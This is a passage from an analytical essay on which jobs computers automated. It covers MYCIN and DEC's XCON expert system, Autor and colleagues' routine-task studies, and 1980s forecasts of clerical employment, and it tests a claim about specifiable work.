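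MYCIN did well in a careful test. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) took ten difficult cases of meningitis and compared MYCIN's prescription for each with the treatment the patient had received and the prescriptions of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5 per cent for the five faculty specialists among the physicians and 30 per cent for the student.

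MYCIN led the best specialist by only two judgements out of 80, and ten cases are too few to conclude that it was better. But it was clearly not much worse, and prescribing for meningitis is far from rote clerical work. The test was easier for MYCIN in one respect, because the program worked from written summaries that already included the history, the physical examination and the laboratory results. Somebody else had looked at the patient, much as ERMA's operator had looked at the cheque. MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not settled whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost or who would be legally responsible.

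XCON, which its developers first called R1, went into routine use. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose each part of their computers, so most orders were unique. Employees called technical editors checked orders for incompatible parts and drew diagrams for the people who assembled the machines. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University.

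*R1* (McDermott, 1980) gives two of XCON's rules in English. One is roughly: if a disk drive with two connections has not been assigned to anything, and two controllers of the type it needs are free, connect the drive to both. An average order contained about 90 components, and XCON applied about 1,000 rules to it. At each step, the program looked for rules whose conditions matched the current state of the order, applied one, and looked again. Programmers didn't have to lay out the whole sequence in advance, and they could, at least in principle, add a rule for a new situation without rewriting the others.

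In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott describes a prototype with about 250 rules that could configure simple orders correctly after three person-months of work. McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but five months later it had 750 rules, and special cases had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. For two parts of the task, the experts swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant, but they were wrong. They usually discovered what they had left out when they saw the program make a mistake.

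In a formal test of 50 orders at the end of 1979, XCON made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC expected XCON would soon get at least 90 per cent of orders right. But between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of the orders. Perhaps a fifth of these reports were misunderstandings by the people who filed them, but most identified real gaps or errors in the rules or the data.

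The program eventually worked well. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that after more than 50 person-years of development it configured more than 97 per cent of orders for DEC's VAX-11 computers, faster and more accurately than before. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the savings at $25 million a year, though it isn't clear who made the estimate. Bobrow and colleagues say the technical editors became more productive and enjoyed their work more, because they could concentrate on the interesting problems, but they don't say whether DEC employed fewer editors.

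By then the harder problem was keeping the rules up to date. Polit, who worked at DEC, thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system (*R1 And Beyond*, 1984). DEC needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before its staff could take over XCON. It later set up a training programme for maintainers, with 14 weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), Soloway, Bachant and Jensen found that about half the rules changed every year and were getting harder to change.

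| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| Mid-1980, after a complete rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| About 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The jump at the end may be partly due to different counting or an out-of-date figure. If the last count is right, DEC was changing about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. Many of these changes were needed because DEC kept bringing out new products, each of which made some of the old rules wrong, and had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent the system's most serious drawback.

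Expert systems suggest that Karpathy describes specifiable work too narrowly when he identifies it with rote procedures that are easy to state. Configuring a VAX computer was skilled work, and the procedure was very hard to state, but DEC got most of it into rules by paying for years of interviews and corrections. Experts who see a mistake can state some rules that they couldn't state when asked. It therefore seems better to describe tasks by how much work it takes to specify them, which varies enormously, than to divide them into specifiable and unspecifiable ones.

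For some tasks, writing explicit rules was impractical. Bobrow and colleagues advised developers to avoid problems that required understanding English or people's intentions, and called common-sense knowledge "a tar pit that should be avoided". They preferred tasks that took an expert an hour or two, because shorter ones were often not worth automating and longer ones usually required too much knowledge. They had also learned that experts in the same field may disagree about method. The developers of a program for interpreting oil-well measurements found out late in the project that the expert whose rules they had used worked quite differently from many colleagues.

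### When rules cost more than they save

Some insurers left their less frequent transactions to clerks because programming them would have cost too much. The calculation behind such a choice is simple. Suppose a program costs *F* to write and *M* a year to maintain, saves *s* each time it runs, and runs *n* times a year for *T* years. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself if

*T* × (*n* × *s* − *M*) > *F*.

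Suppose the payroll program from the start of this section costs $20,000 to write and $2,000 a year to maintain, and saves 50 cents of a clerk's time on every pay cheque. A company with 1,000 workers issues 52,000 cheques a year and saves $24,000 after maintenance, so it recovers the cost of writing the program within the first year. A company with 12 workers issues 624 cheques a year and saves $312, which doesn't cover the maintenance.

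ERMA was economical only on a very large scale. SMECC's *ERMA*, the text of a General Electric talk, describes a $30 million contract for 36 systems to handle two million accounts. That comes to $15 an account, or $12,000 for each of the 2,500 bookkeepers, which was probably about three or four years' wages. SRI puts the bank's cost at about $10 million, but the two figures may not cover the same things. On General Electric's figures, one system cost about $830,000, so a bank with 5,000 accounts would have spent more than $160 on each.

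XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, according to Middlesex University. At 2,000 hours per person-year, its 50 person-years of development come to about an hour and a quarter per order. That may not be much less than a technical editor would have needed to do the job by hand. Labour savings alone might not have justified the project, and a good part of the benefit probably came from accuracy, because customers paid only once their machines were working. With only 800 orders, development would have come to 125 hours per order.

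Variety also makes work harder to specify. Bobrow and colleagues once turned down a project to build an expert system for designing device controllers, the circuits that connect a computer to its disks and printers. They declined because every controller was different, so the rules for one would have been little help with the next. At Xerox, researchers began writing an expert system to help repair a disk unit, a job so complicated that it took up 30 to 50 per cent of a repair group's resources. Before they finished, the manufacturer replaced the unit with one that had a single circuit board, which a technician could swap. As with the cheque, changing the equipment worked better than specifying the task.

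Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of a standard set of calculations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, with most of the fall since 1980. Cheaper computing made it worthwhile to run programs for smaller and smaller jobs, but it did much less to reduce the cost of working out the rules. A software company could spread that cost over thousands of customers if they all needed the same rules, as they largely did for payroll and bookkeeping. It couldn't do so with rules about where to put the parts of a VAX computer, which were of little use to anyone except DEC.

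## How well does routine work explain where computers spread?

The handling of premium bills, cheques and orders for VAX computers is well documented because organisations tried to automate it. Nobody wrote histories of the specifiable tasks that stayed with clerks, so these three cases can't show how reliably computers were used for the work with the clearest rules. Autor and colleagues studied this question using data on the whole American economy from 1960 to 1998. They defined routine tasks as those a machine can do by following explicit rules. They found that industries with a lot of routine work tended to become heavier users of computers, and that people did less routine work in the industries that computerised fastest. The first relationship is weak, and the second has more than one possible explanation.

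### What cheaper computers should do

Computers became cheaper for everyone at once. The ideal experiment would have needed two identical economies, with cheap computing in only one of them. Autor and colleagues instead wrote down a model of what a falling price should do and looked for its consequences in industries that had different amounts of routine work. The model combines two kinds of task to make a single product:

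Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is the amount produced, which sells at a price of 1. L_R is the routine work that people do, C is the routine work that computers do, and L_N is the nonroutine work, which only people do. The model measures all three kinds of work by how much gets done, so a clerk who is twice as fast counts as two. β, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to nonroutine work.

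The formula adds L_R to C because it treats a computer's arithmetic as a perfect substitute for a clerk's. It multiplies the sum by nonroutine work because each kind of task makes the other more productive. A lawyer, for example, can do better research with a comprehensive list of sources.

If clerks and computers are interchangeable, employers will choose whichever does the same calculations for less money. As long as they use both, the routine wage, w_R, must therefore equal the price of computer capital, ρ. When that price falls by 10 per cent, so does the wage for routine work.

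The nonroutine wage, w_N, goes the other way. Let θ be the ratio of routine to nonroutine work, (L_R + C) / L_N. If employers pay for each kind of work what an extra unit adds to output, then

w_R = (1 − β) × θ^(−β)

w_N = β × θ^(1−β)

and therefore w_N / w_R = θ × β / (1 − β). Because w_R equals ρ, the first equation determines how much θ rises when computers get cheaper. For small changes, θ and the wage ratio both rise by 1/β per cent for every 1 per cent fall in ρ.

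Suppose β is 0.5 and both wages start at 0.50. If the price of computers falls by 10 per cent, the routine wage falls to 0.45 and the nonroutine wage rises to about 0.556. The nonroutine wage therefore rises by 23 per cent relative to the routine wage, compared with the estimate of about 20 per cent from the rule for small changes.

A worker might be able to do ten units of routine work a day or nine units of nonroutine work. At the old wages, routine work pays 5.00 and nonroutine work 4.50, so the worker chooses routine work. At the new wages, routine work pays 4.50 and nonroutine work 5.00, so the worker switches. The economy now uses 23 per cent more routine work for each unit of nonroutine work, but people do less routine work than before, and computers do all of the extra.

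The model assumes that every worker always supplies one unit of labour and can change tasks without retraining, so nobody can be unemployed. It therefore predicts what people do at work and how much they earn, but not whether a bookkeeper will still have a job. Autor and colleagues also point out that it doesn't clearly predict whether industries with more routine work gain or lose workers relative to others, because these industries buy more computers but also benefit most from falling computer prices.

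To get a testable prediction, they gave each industry its own β. Computers cost the same everywhere, but industries with more routine work should respond more when the price falls. The predicted difference need not be large. Suppose every industry sells 2 per cent more when it cuts its price by 1 per cent, and the nonroutine wage stays the same. If computers become 10 per cent cheaper, an industry where routine work makes up 70 per cent of costs will use about 20 per cent more routine work, counting work done by both people and computers. An industry where routine work makes up 30 per cent of costs will use about 15 per cent more.

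### Scoring jobs for routine work

The test required a measure of how routine each job was. Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the US Department of Labor first published in 1939 to help employment offices match people with jobs. The department's examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations on 44 scales, such as training time and physical demands. Autor and colleagues averaged the ratings from the 1977 edition within about 450 broader census occupations. They assigned workers in large census and survey samples from 1960 to 1998 the averages for their occupation and sex.

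No scale recorded whether a machine could do the work, so they picked five that seemed close to the kinds of task they had in mind:

| Kind of task | Rating used | Examples from the examiners' handbook | Change in average score, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Routine cognitive | Adaptability to work with set limits, tolerances or standards | Operating a billing machine, checking voter lists | −8.7 |
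| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | Packing eggs and fruit, attaching hands to watches | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematics needed | Calculating interest, analysing aerodynamic systems | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine interactive | Direction, control and planning | Designing buildings, prosecuting in court | +11.5 |
| Nonroutine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Driving a bus, pruning trees | −4.9 |

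The scores are centiles of the 1960 workforce, so the 1960 average on each scale is 50. A group of workers with a score of 80 for finger dexterity had jobs that required more of it than the jobs of 80 per cent of workers in 1960. The average for routine cognitive work fell from 53.1 in 1970 to 44.4 in 1998.

These averages use the 1977 ratings for every year, so they leave out any change in what a bookkeeper or secretary did. They rose or fell because occupations' shares of total employment changed, and they don't show how many workers each occupation had.

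### Did routine industries use more computers?

For each of 140 industries, Autor and colleagues divided the two routine scores in 1960 by the sum of all five. The resulting routine share averaged 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. They then ranked the industries by the proportion of workers who used a computer in 1997 and estimated this line:

computer-use rank in 1997 = −24.56 + 1.85 × routine share in 1960

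An industry with a routine share of 45 per cent has a predicted rank of about 59 out of 100, compared with about 40 for an industry with a share of 35 per cent. That difference corresponds to about 13 percentage points in the proportion of workers who used a computer. The standard error of the slope is 0.48, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The result also held when Autor and colleagues used computer data from 1984 and when they calculated the routine share in other ways.

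But the routine share accounts for only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries (R² = 0.10). The typical error in the predicted rank is about 27 places. If two industries are picked at random, the more routine one will use more computers roughly 60 per cent of the time.

Someone in 1980 could have made this prediction, since both the ratings and the 1960 census were available by then. It would have been somewhat better than chance, but not reliable enough to use in choosing a career. The scores for routine work are certainly inaccurate, and such errors make a real relationship look weaker than it is. With a better measure, the R² might have been much higher.

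A further problem for Karpathy's claim is that this test has only one explanatory variable, so it can't show that specifiability predicted computer use better than, say, the share of an industry's workers who had desks or college degrees. Earlier studies had found a strong correlation between computers and college-educated workers. Autor and colleagues wanted to explain that correlation, so they had no particular reason to compare predictors.

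Computer use is also a poor measure of task automation. The survey asked people whether they used a computer directly at work, and counted only machines with a keyboard and monitor. An office where everyone writes letters on a personal computer scores high, although people still do the writing. A mainframe that calculates the payroll overnight takes over clerks' work, but those clerks don't add to the score unless they use computers for something else. Heavy computer use doesn't imply job losses either. The economist James Bessen later found that employment tended to grow faster in occupations that used computers more.

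Autor and colleagues had no figures on computer use in 1960, but thought it was probably close to zero in every industry. That assumption is safe for computers on desks but much less safe for the work computers did, because large insurers already had mainframes. The test therefore mostly measures where terminals and personal computers spread, and misses much of the bulk processing that companies had automated earlier.

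### Did people then do less routine work?

Routine work began to decline later than the history of mainframes might suggest. During the 1960s, the average score rose by 2.2 centiles for routine cognitive work and by 4.0 for routine manual work. Autor and colleagues treat that decade as a time before computers mattered much, but mainframes were spreading quickly through big offices. The number of keypunch operators and file clerks was also growing quickly, and their jobs presumably scored high on both scales. These new jobs may have masked, in the average scores, any routine work that the machines replaced.

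From the 1970s, industries where computer use grew faster also moved away from routine cognitive work faster, and the relationship became steeper each decade. In the 1990s, an industry where computer use grew at the average pace, about 19 percentage points over the decade, lost an estimated 3.4 centiles of routine cognitive work. The actual average fall was 3.6 centiles, so computers can account for nearly all of it. In the 1960s, changes in tasks had no clear relationship to the later growth of computer use, as expected if computers were the cause.

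Computer use explains the average change much better than the differences between industries. It accounts for at most 12 per cent of the variation in any of these decade-by-decade comparisons. For routine manual work, the relationship is statistically clear only in the 1990s.

It is also odd to use the growth of computer use between 1984 and 1997 to explain what happened in the 1970s. Autor and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with national accounts data on how much each industry invested in computers in each decade. Industries that invested more in computers per worker again shifted further from both kinds of routine work. Investment in other kinds of capital made little difference, which is good evidence that the pattern has something to do with computers specifically, rather than with industries that had a lot of money to spend modernising everything.

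Tasks also changed within jobs that kept the same title. In 1976, the Department of Labor's careers handbook described most secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000, it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. To see whether such changes were common, Autor and colleagues compared the examiners' ratings from 1977 with those from 1991 for 470 occupations. Routine cognitive work fell more in occupations where computer use grew faster. The ratings for finger dexterity showed no such relationship.

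The comparison is incomplete because the examiners updated only some occupations. These accounted for 73 per cent of employment, and the examiners chose them partly because they expected changes. Autor and colleagues assumed that the other occupations had not changed, so their estimate of the total change is probably too low. Even so, computer-related changes within occupations accounted for almost 40 per cent of their estimate of how much computers increased the demand for college graduates in the 1980s and 1990s.

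### Do the scores measure specifiable work?

The theory is partly true by definition, since a routine task is one that a machine can do, but the statistical tests mostly avoid this circularity. The examiners rated jobs without considering what a program could do, so computers could have spread first through jobs with low scores for set standards and finger dexterity. That they didn't is an empirical finding. But the ratings avoid the circularity only because they measure something other than specifiability.

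Finger dexterity is the more doubtful of the two. Surgeons need it as much as assembly workers do. The handbook's own examples include baking from a recipe, sewing trimmings on clothes and packing eggs, and probably no one in 1977 could have written complete rules for handling an egg. A job can be repetitive, like attaching hands to watches all day, without being programmable.

The standards measure seems closer to the idea. Copying figures with a billing machine or working out a latitude means getting one right answer by a known method. But people can set an exact standard for a result without being able to state the method. Keypunching had a very strict standard, since a second operator checked every digit, and computers still couldn't read the forms. The measure may partly reflect how easy the work is to check, which is closer to what Karpathy calls verifiability.

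Autor and colleagues also had to use judgement, as well as their definition, to choose examples of each kind of task. They listed medical diagnosis as a nonroutine task that computers would help people to do, although MYCIN had already done part of it with explicit rules. They may still have been right about medicine as a whole.

They checked how much their choice of scales mattered by combining each one with several plausible alternatives. The broad pattern held, with exceptions. The combined measure of routine cognitive work, the most relevant one for offices, had a statistically clear relationship with computers only in the 1990s. The combined measure of nonroutine interactive work had one even in the 1960s, when there should have been none. They conclude that "variable choice does matter" and that a survey designed for the purpose would give a better test.

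### Later tests

West Germany had something closer to such a survey. At intervals from 1979 to 1999, it asked workers which activities they performed on the job. *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands* (Spitz-Oener, 2006) used the answers to follow changes within occupations. Occupations required more complex skills in 1999 than in 1979, and the change was greatest where computers spread fastest. The working paper that preceded the article, *Are Skill Requirements in the Workplace Rising?* (2004), reports that computers replaced routine tasks and complemented analytical and interactive ones, even among people of similar age or education in the same occupation.

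This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on American examiners or on finger dexterity, but it has its own measurement problems. *Changes in workplace tasks in Germany*, a later study of the same surveys, argues that the task questions are not readily comparable from one survey to the next. It also finds that different ways of categorizing the activities lead to different conclusions about how work changed.

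The size of the effect is correspondingly uncertain. Spitz-Oener's working paper attributed about 50 per cent of the rise in workers' education to changes within occupations, but the published article attributed about 36 per cent. In a 2001 draft, Autor and colleagues calculated that changes in tasks explained 30 to 40 per cent of the shift in American demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998, but they raised the estimate to 60 per cent in the 2003 version. The direction of these effects seems more certain than any of the percentages.

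In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, the economists David Autor and David Dorn (2013) compared places instead of industries. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting areas and calculated what share of each area's workers had routine-intensive jobs in 1980. Areas with a larger share later adopted personal computers faster. More of their less-educated workers also moved into service jobs such as cleaning, food service and security, which are hard to automate but pay little. Nationally, the share of hours that people without any college education worked in such jobs rose by about half between 1980 and 2005.

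Areas with many routine jobs in 1980 might have had something else in common, such as a temporary boom, so Autor and Dorn also predicted each area's routine share from its mix of industries in 1950. They got similar results. Their study is a new test of the theory, but it gives no extra reason to trust the scores, because it measures routine work with the same two ratings, set standards and finger dexterity.

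Newspaper job advertisements provide a more independent check. In *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017) analysed about 4.2 million of them from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. They counted how often the advertisements used words from Spitz-Oener's lists for each kind of task, plus synonyms found with a program that groups words used in similar contexts.

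Words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 1.01 per thousand in the early 1960s to 0.57 per thousand in the late 1990s. Words for routine manual tasks fell more steeply, while those for nonroutine interactive tasks rose from 3.36 to 5.83 per thousand. The decline in routine tasks came at least as much from changes within occupations as from workers moving between them.

A job advertisement describes the work an employer wants done, which may differ from what the new employee does. The wording of advertisements also follows fashion, and use of the phrase "team player" probably grew more than teamwork itself. More importantly, these word counts show that routine work declined, but not that computers caused the decline. They do make it harder to dismiss the decline as a quirk of the government's ratings.

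The changes within occupations make forecasting harder. Someone who carefully listed a secretary's tasks in 1980 and worked out which ones a computer could do would have been analysing a job whose tasks were about to change substantially.

Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, extended the original American series to 2009. They also had to adjust the earlier years to fit newer job categories, so some of their figures differ from those of 2003:

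| Average score | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2009 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine cognitive | 50.0 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 46.9 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| Routine manual | 50.0 | 55.3 | 54.9 | 52.6 | 47.6 | 45.2 |
| Nonroutine analytic | 50.0 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| Nonroutine interactive | 50.0 | 49.9 | 57.9 | 62.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| Nonroutine manual | 50.0 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

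Routine work kept declining, as the theory predicts. Most of the decline came after 1980, which fits the spread of desktop computers much better than the spread of mainframes.

The nonroutine scores are harder to explain. Analytic and interactive work stopped growing around 2000, although computers kept getting cheaper and, under the model, this should have drawn still more people into such work. Autor and Price call this a puzzle. In their revised figures, both kinds of work also grew fastest in the 1970s, before most offices had desktop computers, though some of that growth may come from a change in the census categories between 1970 and 1980. Still, the theory seems to have predicted the work people would leave better than the work they would move into.

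### Schooling, women's jobs and trade

Rising education doesn't fully explain the move away from routine work. Americans were getting more education throughout this period, and employers with more graduates to choose from might have created more analytical jobs even without computers. But Autor and colleagues found that work also changed among people with the same level of education. Between 1980 and 1998, high-school graduates moved out of routine work, and did so faster in industries that computerised faster. Shifts within education levels made up 92 per cent of the decline in routine cognitive work that the estimates link to computers.

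By the same calculation, only 24 per cent of the computer-related growth in analytic work took place within education groups. The results for college graduates and for people who had not finished high school were also too imprecise to be sure of. More schooling therefore seems to explain part of the growth of analytic work fairly well, but the decline of routine work poorly.

Women's employment is a more serious complication, because women did most clerical work. In Autor and Price's figures, the average routine cognitive score of women's jobs fell from 56.6 in 1980 to 36.9 in 2009, while the average for men's jobs fell only from 46.9 to 40.3. Computers may have taken over the tasks of typists and file clerks, but women were also gaining access to professions that had largely excluded them. A woman who became a lawyer in 1985 instead of a legal secretary would have lowered the women's average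 even if no law firm had bought a computer.

Autor and colleagues found that the relationship between computers and tasks looks similar when they analyse men and women separately. The relationship within occupations also changed little when they accounted for the growing share of women in each. This answers the suggestion that women's entry into work created the whole pattern. But their method couldn't really separate how much of the fall in women's scores came from computers and how much came from better opportunities. They acknowledge that employers in an industry decide about computers and tasks together, so an employer who already wanted to reorganise the office may have bought the computers for that purpose.

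Trade is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because precise instructions help a distant worker as much as they help a machine. Autor and Price describe routine tasks as work that either a computer or a less-educated worker in a developing country could do with little discretion. The tasks that can be programmed and the tasks that can be sent abroad overlap a good deal, and data entry is an example of both. There are exceptions, though. Interpreting an X-ray takes a lot of judgement, but a doctor abroad can do it, and an actuary's calculations are easy to program even if nobody would send them overseas.

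The original results survived when Autor and colleagues took account of each industry's imports and exports. Most of the decline in routine work also happened within industries, so the main cause was not factories closing while hospitals expanded. Neither finding fully rules out offshoring as an explanation. An insurer that sends its forms to be keyed in another country stays in the same industry and employs fewer data-entry clerks, and it may buy more computers to handle the files that come back. A clerk who lost a job that way would have been right to worry about specifiable work in 1980. Whether a computer or a person abroad took over the work matters more for Karpathy's argument, because some of the apparent success of specifiability in predicting what computers would do may be success in predicting what people elsewhere would do for less money.

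## Would the rule have forecast clerical jobs in the 1980s?

In 1984, using specifiability to predict which clerical jobs would shrink would have been slightly less accurate than predicting that every job would grow. But the rule would have predicted fairly well which jobs would grow more slowly than total employment. Professional forecasters also made mistakes. The government's statisticians missed the collapse in typing jobs, and two academics who took office automation more seriously predicted a fall in clerical employment that had not happened by 2000.

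### Staffing ratios

Every two years the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) forecasts how many Americans will work in each occupation about a decade later. Hunt and Hunt describe how it did this in the early 1980s. The bureau started with a forecast of the whole economy and worked out how much each industry would produce and how many workers it would need. It then divided those workers among occupations with staffing ratios. A staffing ratio is the share of an industry's workers who belong to a given occupation, so the forecast for occupation *i* is

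E_i = Σ_j (r_ij × N_j)

where N_j is the number of workers in industry *j* and r_ij is the occupation's staffing ratio there.

Suppose banks employ a million people, 30 per cent of them tellers. The bureau expects banks to grow by 20 per cent and cash machines to reduce the tellers' share to 27 per cent. It will forecast 324,000 tellers, 8 per cent more than today's 300,000, even though machines will have taken over some of their work. Knowing how specifiable the work is helps a forecaster estimate the staffing ratio, but not how fast banks will grow.

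BLS analysts changed the ratios by judgement. For the forecasts from 1984 to 1995, their guidelines defined a "moderate" change in a ratio as 5 to 9 per cent and a "very significant" one as 20 per cent or more. Hunt and Hunt complain that the analysts did not publish their reasons for each change. To find out what the analysts had assumed, Hunt and Hunt recalculated the bureau's earlier forecast, for 1982 to 1995, using the 1982 ratios. Clerical employment would then have grown by 29.6 per cent, compared with the 26.5 per cent that BLS forecast. The bureau therefore expected new technology, together with every other change in how industries used clerks, to eliminate only about 588,000 clerical jobs in 13 years, out of roughly 24 million.

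The total is small, but the changes for particular jobs are large. Changes in staffing ratios alone would have reduced the number of central-office telephone operators by 56 per cent, data-entry operators by 48 per cent, stenographers by 33 per cent and file clerks by 26 per cent. They would have increased the number of cashiers by 16 per cent, although shops were already installing electronic checkouts. Hunt and Hunt noticed that many of the declining jobs were in back offices, away from customers. They couldn't tell whether BLS thought these jobs were easier to automate or that customers would insist on dealing with a person.

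The forecast as a whole was cautious. For most major occupational groups, BLS expected staffing ratios to change less than half as fast each year as they had in the 1970s. Hunt and Hunt suggest that the bureau had learned from experience, since experts had usually predicted larger disruptions than occurred. They consider this caution appropriate in forecasts that people use to choose careers.

### Leontief and Duchin's typists

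Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin, economists at New York University, made much bolder assumptions in *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000* (1984). They used an input-output model, a set of tables showing what each industry needs from the others, and how much of each kind of labour it needs, to produce its output. They took most of their demand forecast from BLS, then reduced the labour requirements to allow for computers, robots and electronic office equipment.

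They assumed that word processors would affect all of typists' work and save 80 per cent of the time it took, and that 70 per cent of typists would have one by 1990. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 56 per cent cut in the labour needed to type a given amount of text. They also assumed that 24 per cent of secretaries typed full time and that the rest spent a fifth of their time typing. Typing would then take up about 39 per cent of secretaries' time, and word processors would save 56 per cent of that, or about 22 per cent of their total time. They allowed separately for savings from networks that linked office machines.

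The 80 per cent figure had weak support. According to Hunt and Hunt, it matches the most optimistic source that Leontief and Duchin cited, a magazine article claiming that word processing could increase output by 500 to 1,000 per cent. (A typist who saves 80 per cent of the time can produce five times as much, a gain of 400 per cent.) Leontief and Duchin also cited research that found savings of up to 50 per cent, including at a Wall Street law firm, and of 20 per cent at a research organisation. With those figures, the cut in typing labour by 1990 would have been 35 or 14 per cent instead of 56.

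Leontief and Duchin also assumed that word processing would create no lasting new work. They thought people might ask for extra drafts at first, but that a well-managed office would stop this. Hunt and Hunt call this assumption untenable, because offices bought word processors partly to produce more revisions, form letters and updated reports. They also point out that a firm with one secretary can't lay off a fraction of a worker, and that banks and insurers already had much of the equipment and couldn't get the same gains from introducing it again.

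Leontief and Duchin's model also allowed no productivity growth except from computers, so any occupation that computers barely affected had to expand in line with output. They therefore projected that the number of farm workers would grow by 46 per cent between 1982 and 1995, after decades of decline. This implausible result makes their totals hard to use as forecasts, but their assumptions about office work can still be judged separately. Hunt and Hunt give them credit for stating those assumptions openly.

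### Forecasts for banks and insurers

Matthew Drennan of Columbia University (1983) forecast employment in six office industries, including banking and insurance, mostly by extending past trends. Clerks' share of employment there had fallen from 43 per cent in 1970 to 40 per cent in 1978. Drennan expected it to fall to 37 per cent in 1990, while the number of clerks rose from 3.1 million to 4.2 million. In an alternative forecast that assumed faster productivity growth, the number rose to only 3.9 million. Hunt and Hunt object that he did not account for higher productivity also reducing prices and bringing in more business.

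J. David Roessner and colleagues at Georgia Tech (1984) looked further ahead, to 2000. They asked eight experts from banking and eight from insurance about future technology, then estimated how much time it would save in each kind of clerical work. They expected machines that read documents and recognise speech to be in widespread use by 1992, and software that writes itself by 1998. Their main forecast was that clerical employment in banking would rise from 1.10 million in 1980 to 1.26 million in 1990, then fall to 824,000 in 2000.

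Roessner's forecast leaves almost no room for a rule like Karpathy's, because it predicts similar time savings for every group of clerks. Whether they filed papers, answered telephones or supervised other clerks, by 2000 each group would need between 39 and 47 per cent of the time it had needed in 1980 for the same work. Roessner suggested that wherever automation lagged, market efforts to automate would increase to close the gap. Hunt and Hunt found this implausible because recent experience had been so uneven. Between 1970 and 1978, typists' share of bank employment fell by 24 per cent, while tellers' share rose by 15 per cent and computer operators' share more than doubled.

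Tellers were the largest group in Roessner's forecast for banks, and his figures imply that their number would fall from about 411,000 in 1980 to 290,000 in 2000. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, by the bureau's economists Alpert and Auyer (2003), gives the actual number in 2000 as 555,000, which was 33,000 more than in 1988.

### What had happened by 1995

The table shows percentage changes in employment. BLS forecast 1995 twice, once from 1982 and once from 1984.

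| Occupation | Leontief and Duchin, 1982–95 | BLS forecast, 1982–95 | BLS forecast, 1984–95 | Actual, 1984–95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stenographers | – | −7.8 | −41.2 | −39.2 |
| Typists | – | +15.8 | +3.5 | −28.1 |
| Payroll clerks | – | +33.6 | −5.6 | −15.2 |
| Bank tellers | −18.2 | +30.0 | +5.1 | +9.7 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | – | +17.3 | +6.9 | +9.8 |
| Secretaries | −7.2 | +30.0 | +10.5 | +11.6 |
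| Computer programmers | – | – | +77.6 | +26.9 |
| File clerks | – | +9.1 | +3.4 | +30.6 |
| Cashiers | +39.4 | +48.2 | +30.3 | +52.8 |
| All clerical jobs | −1.4 | +26.5 | +10.5 | +20.5 |
| All jobs | +34.0 | +28.1 | +15.0 | +21.8 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The forecasts from 1982 start in a deep recession, so some of the growth they project is recovery. BLS also changed its job classification in between, and the clerical totals in the last two columns leave out cashiers. Even so, the bureau revised its forecasts a great deal in two years. It went from expecting a third more payroll clerks to expecting fewer, and it cut its forecast for tellers from 30 per cent growth to 5 per cent.

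The later forecast was quite good for most of these jobs. BLS got the direction of change right for every occupation in the table except typists, and came very close for stenographers and secretaries. It forecast 292,000 too many typists, mainly because its staffing ratios were wrong. With perfect ratios and the same industry forecasts, the error would have been 8 per cent instead of 44 per cent. BLS analysts had expected word processors to reduce the need for typists, but they assumed that most offices that would use the machines already had them.

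The bureau also forecast far too much growth in programming jobs, partly because it did not foresee that better software would let other people do so much of this work. Both mistakes fit the view that forecasters imagine too little change. Of 348 occupations whose definitions stayed the same, 117 shrank between 1984 and 1995, and the bureau had forecast a decline in only 37 of those. It later told its analysts to make bigger adjustments, so that a "moderate" change in a staffing ratio meant 20 per cent and a "very significant" one at least 50 per cent.

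Leontief and Duchin got the direction wrong for tellers and were far off for clerical work as a whole. Their forecast for secretaries was probably better than it looks. They counted 4.95 million secretaries in 1982, more than twice as many as BLS did, so their category almost certainly included typists and stenographers. In the BLS figures, these three occupations together grew from 4.14 million in 1984 to 4.17 million in 1995, or by 0.6 per cent. BLS had forecast growth of 6.8 per cent, and Leontief and Duchin a fall of 7.2 per cent. Ignoring the difference in starting year, their error was not much larger than that of BLS.

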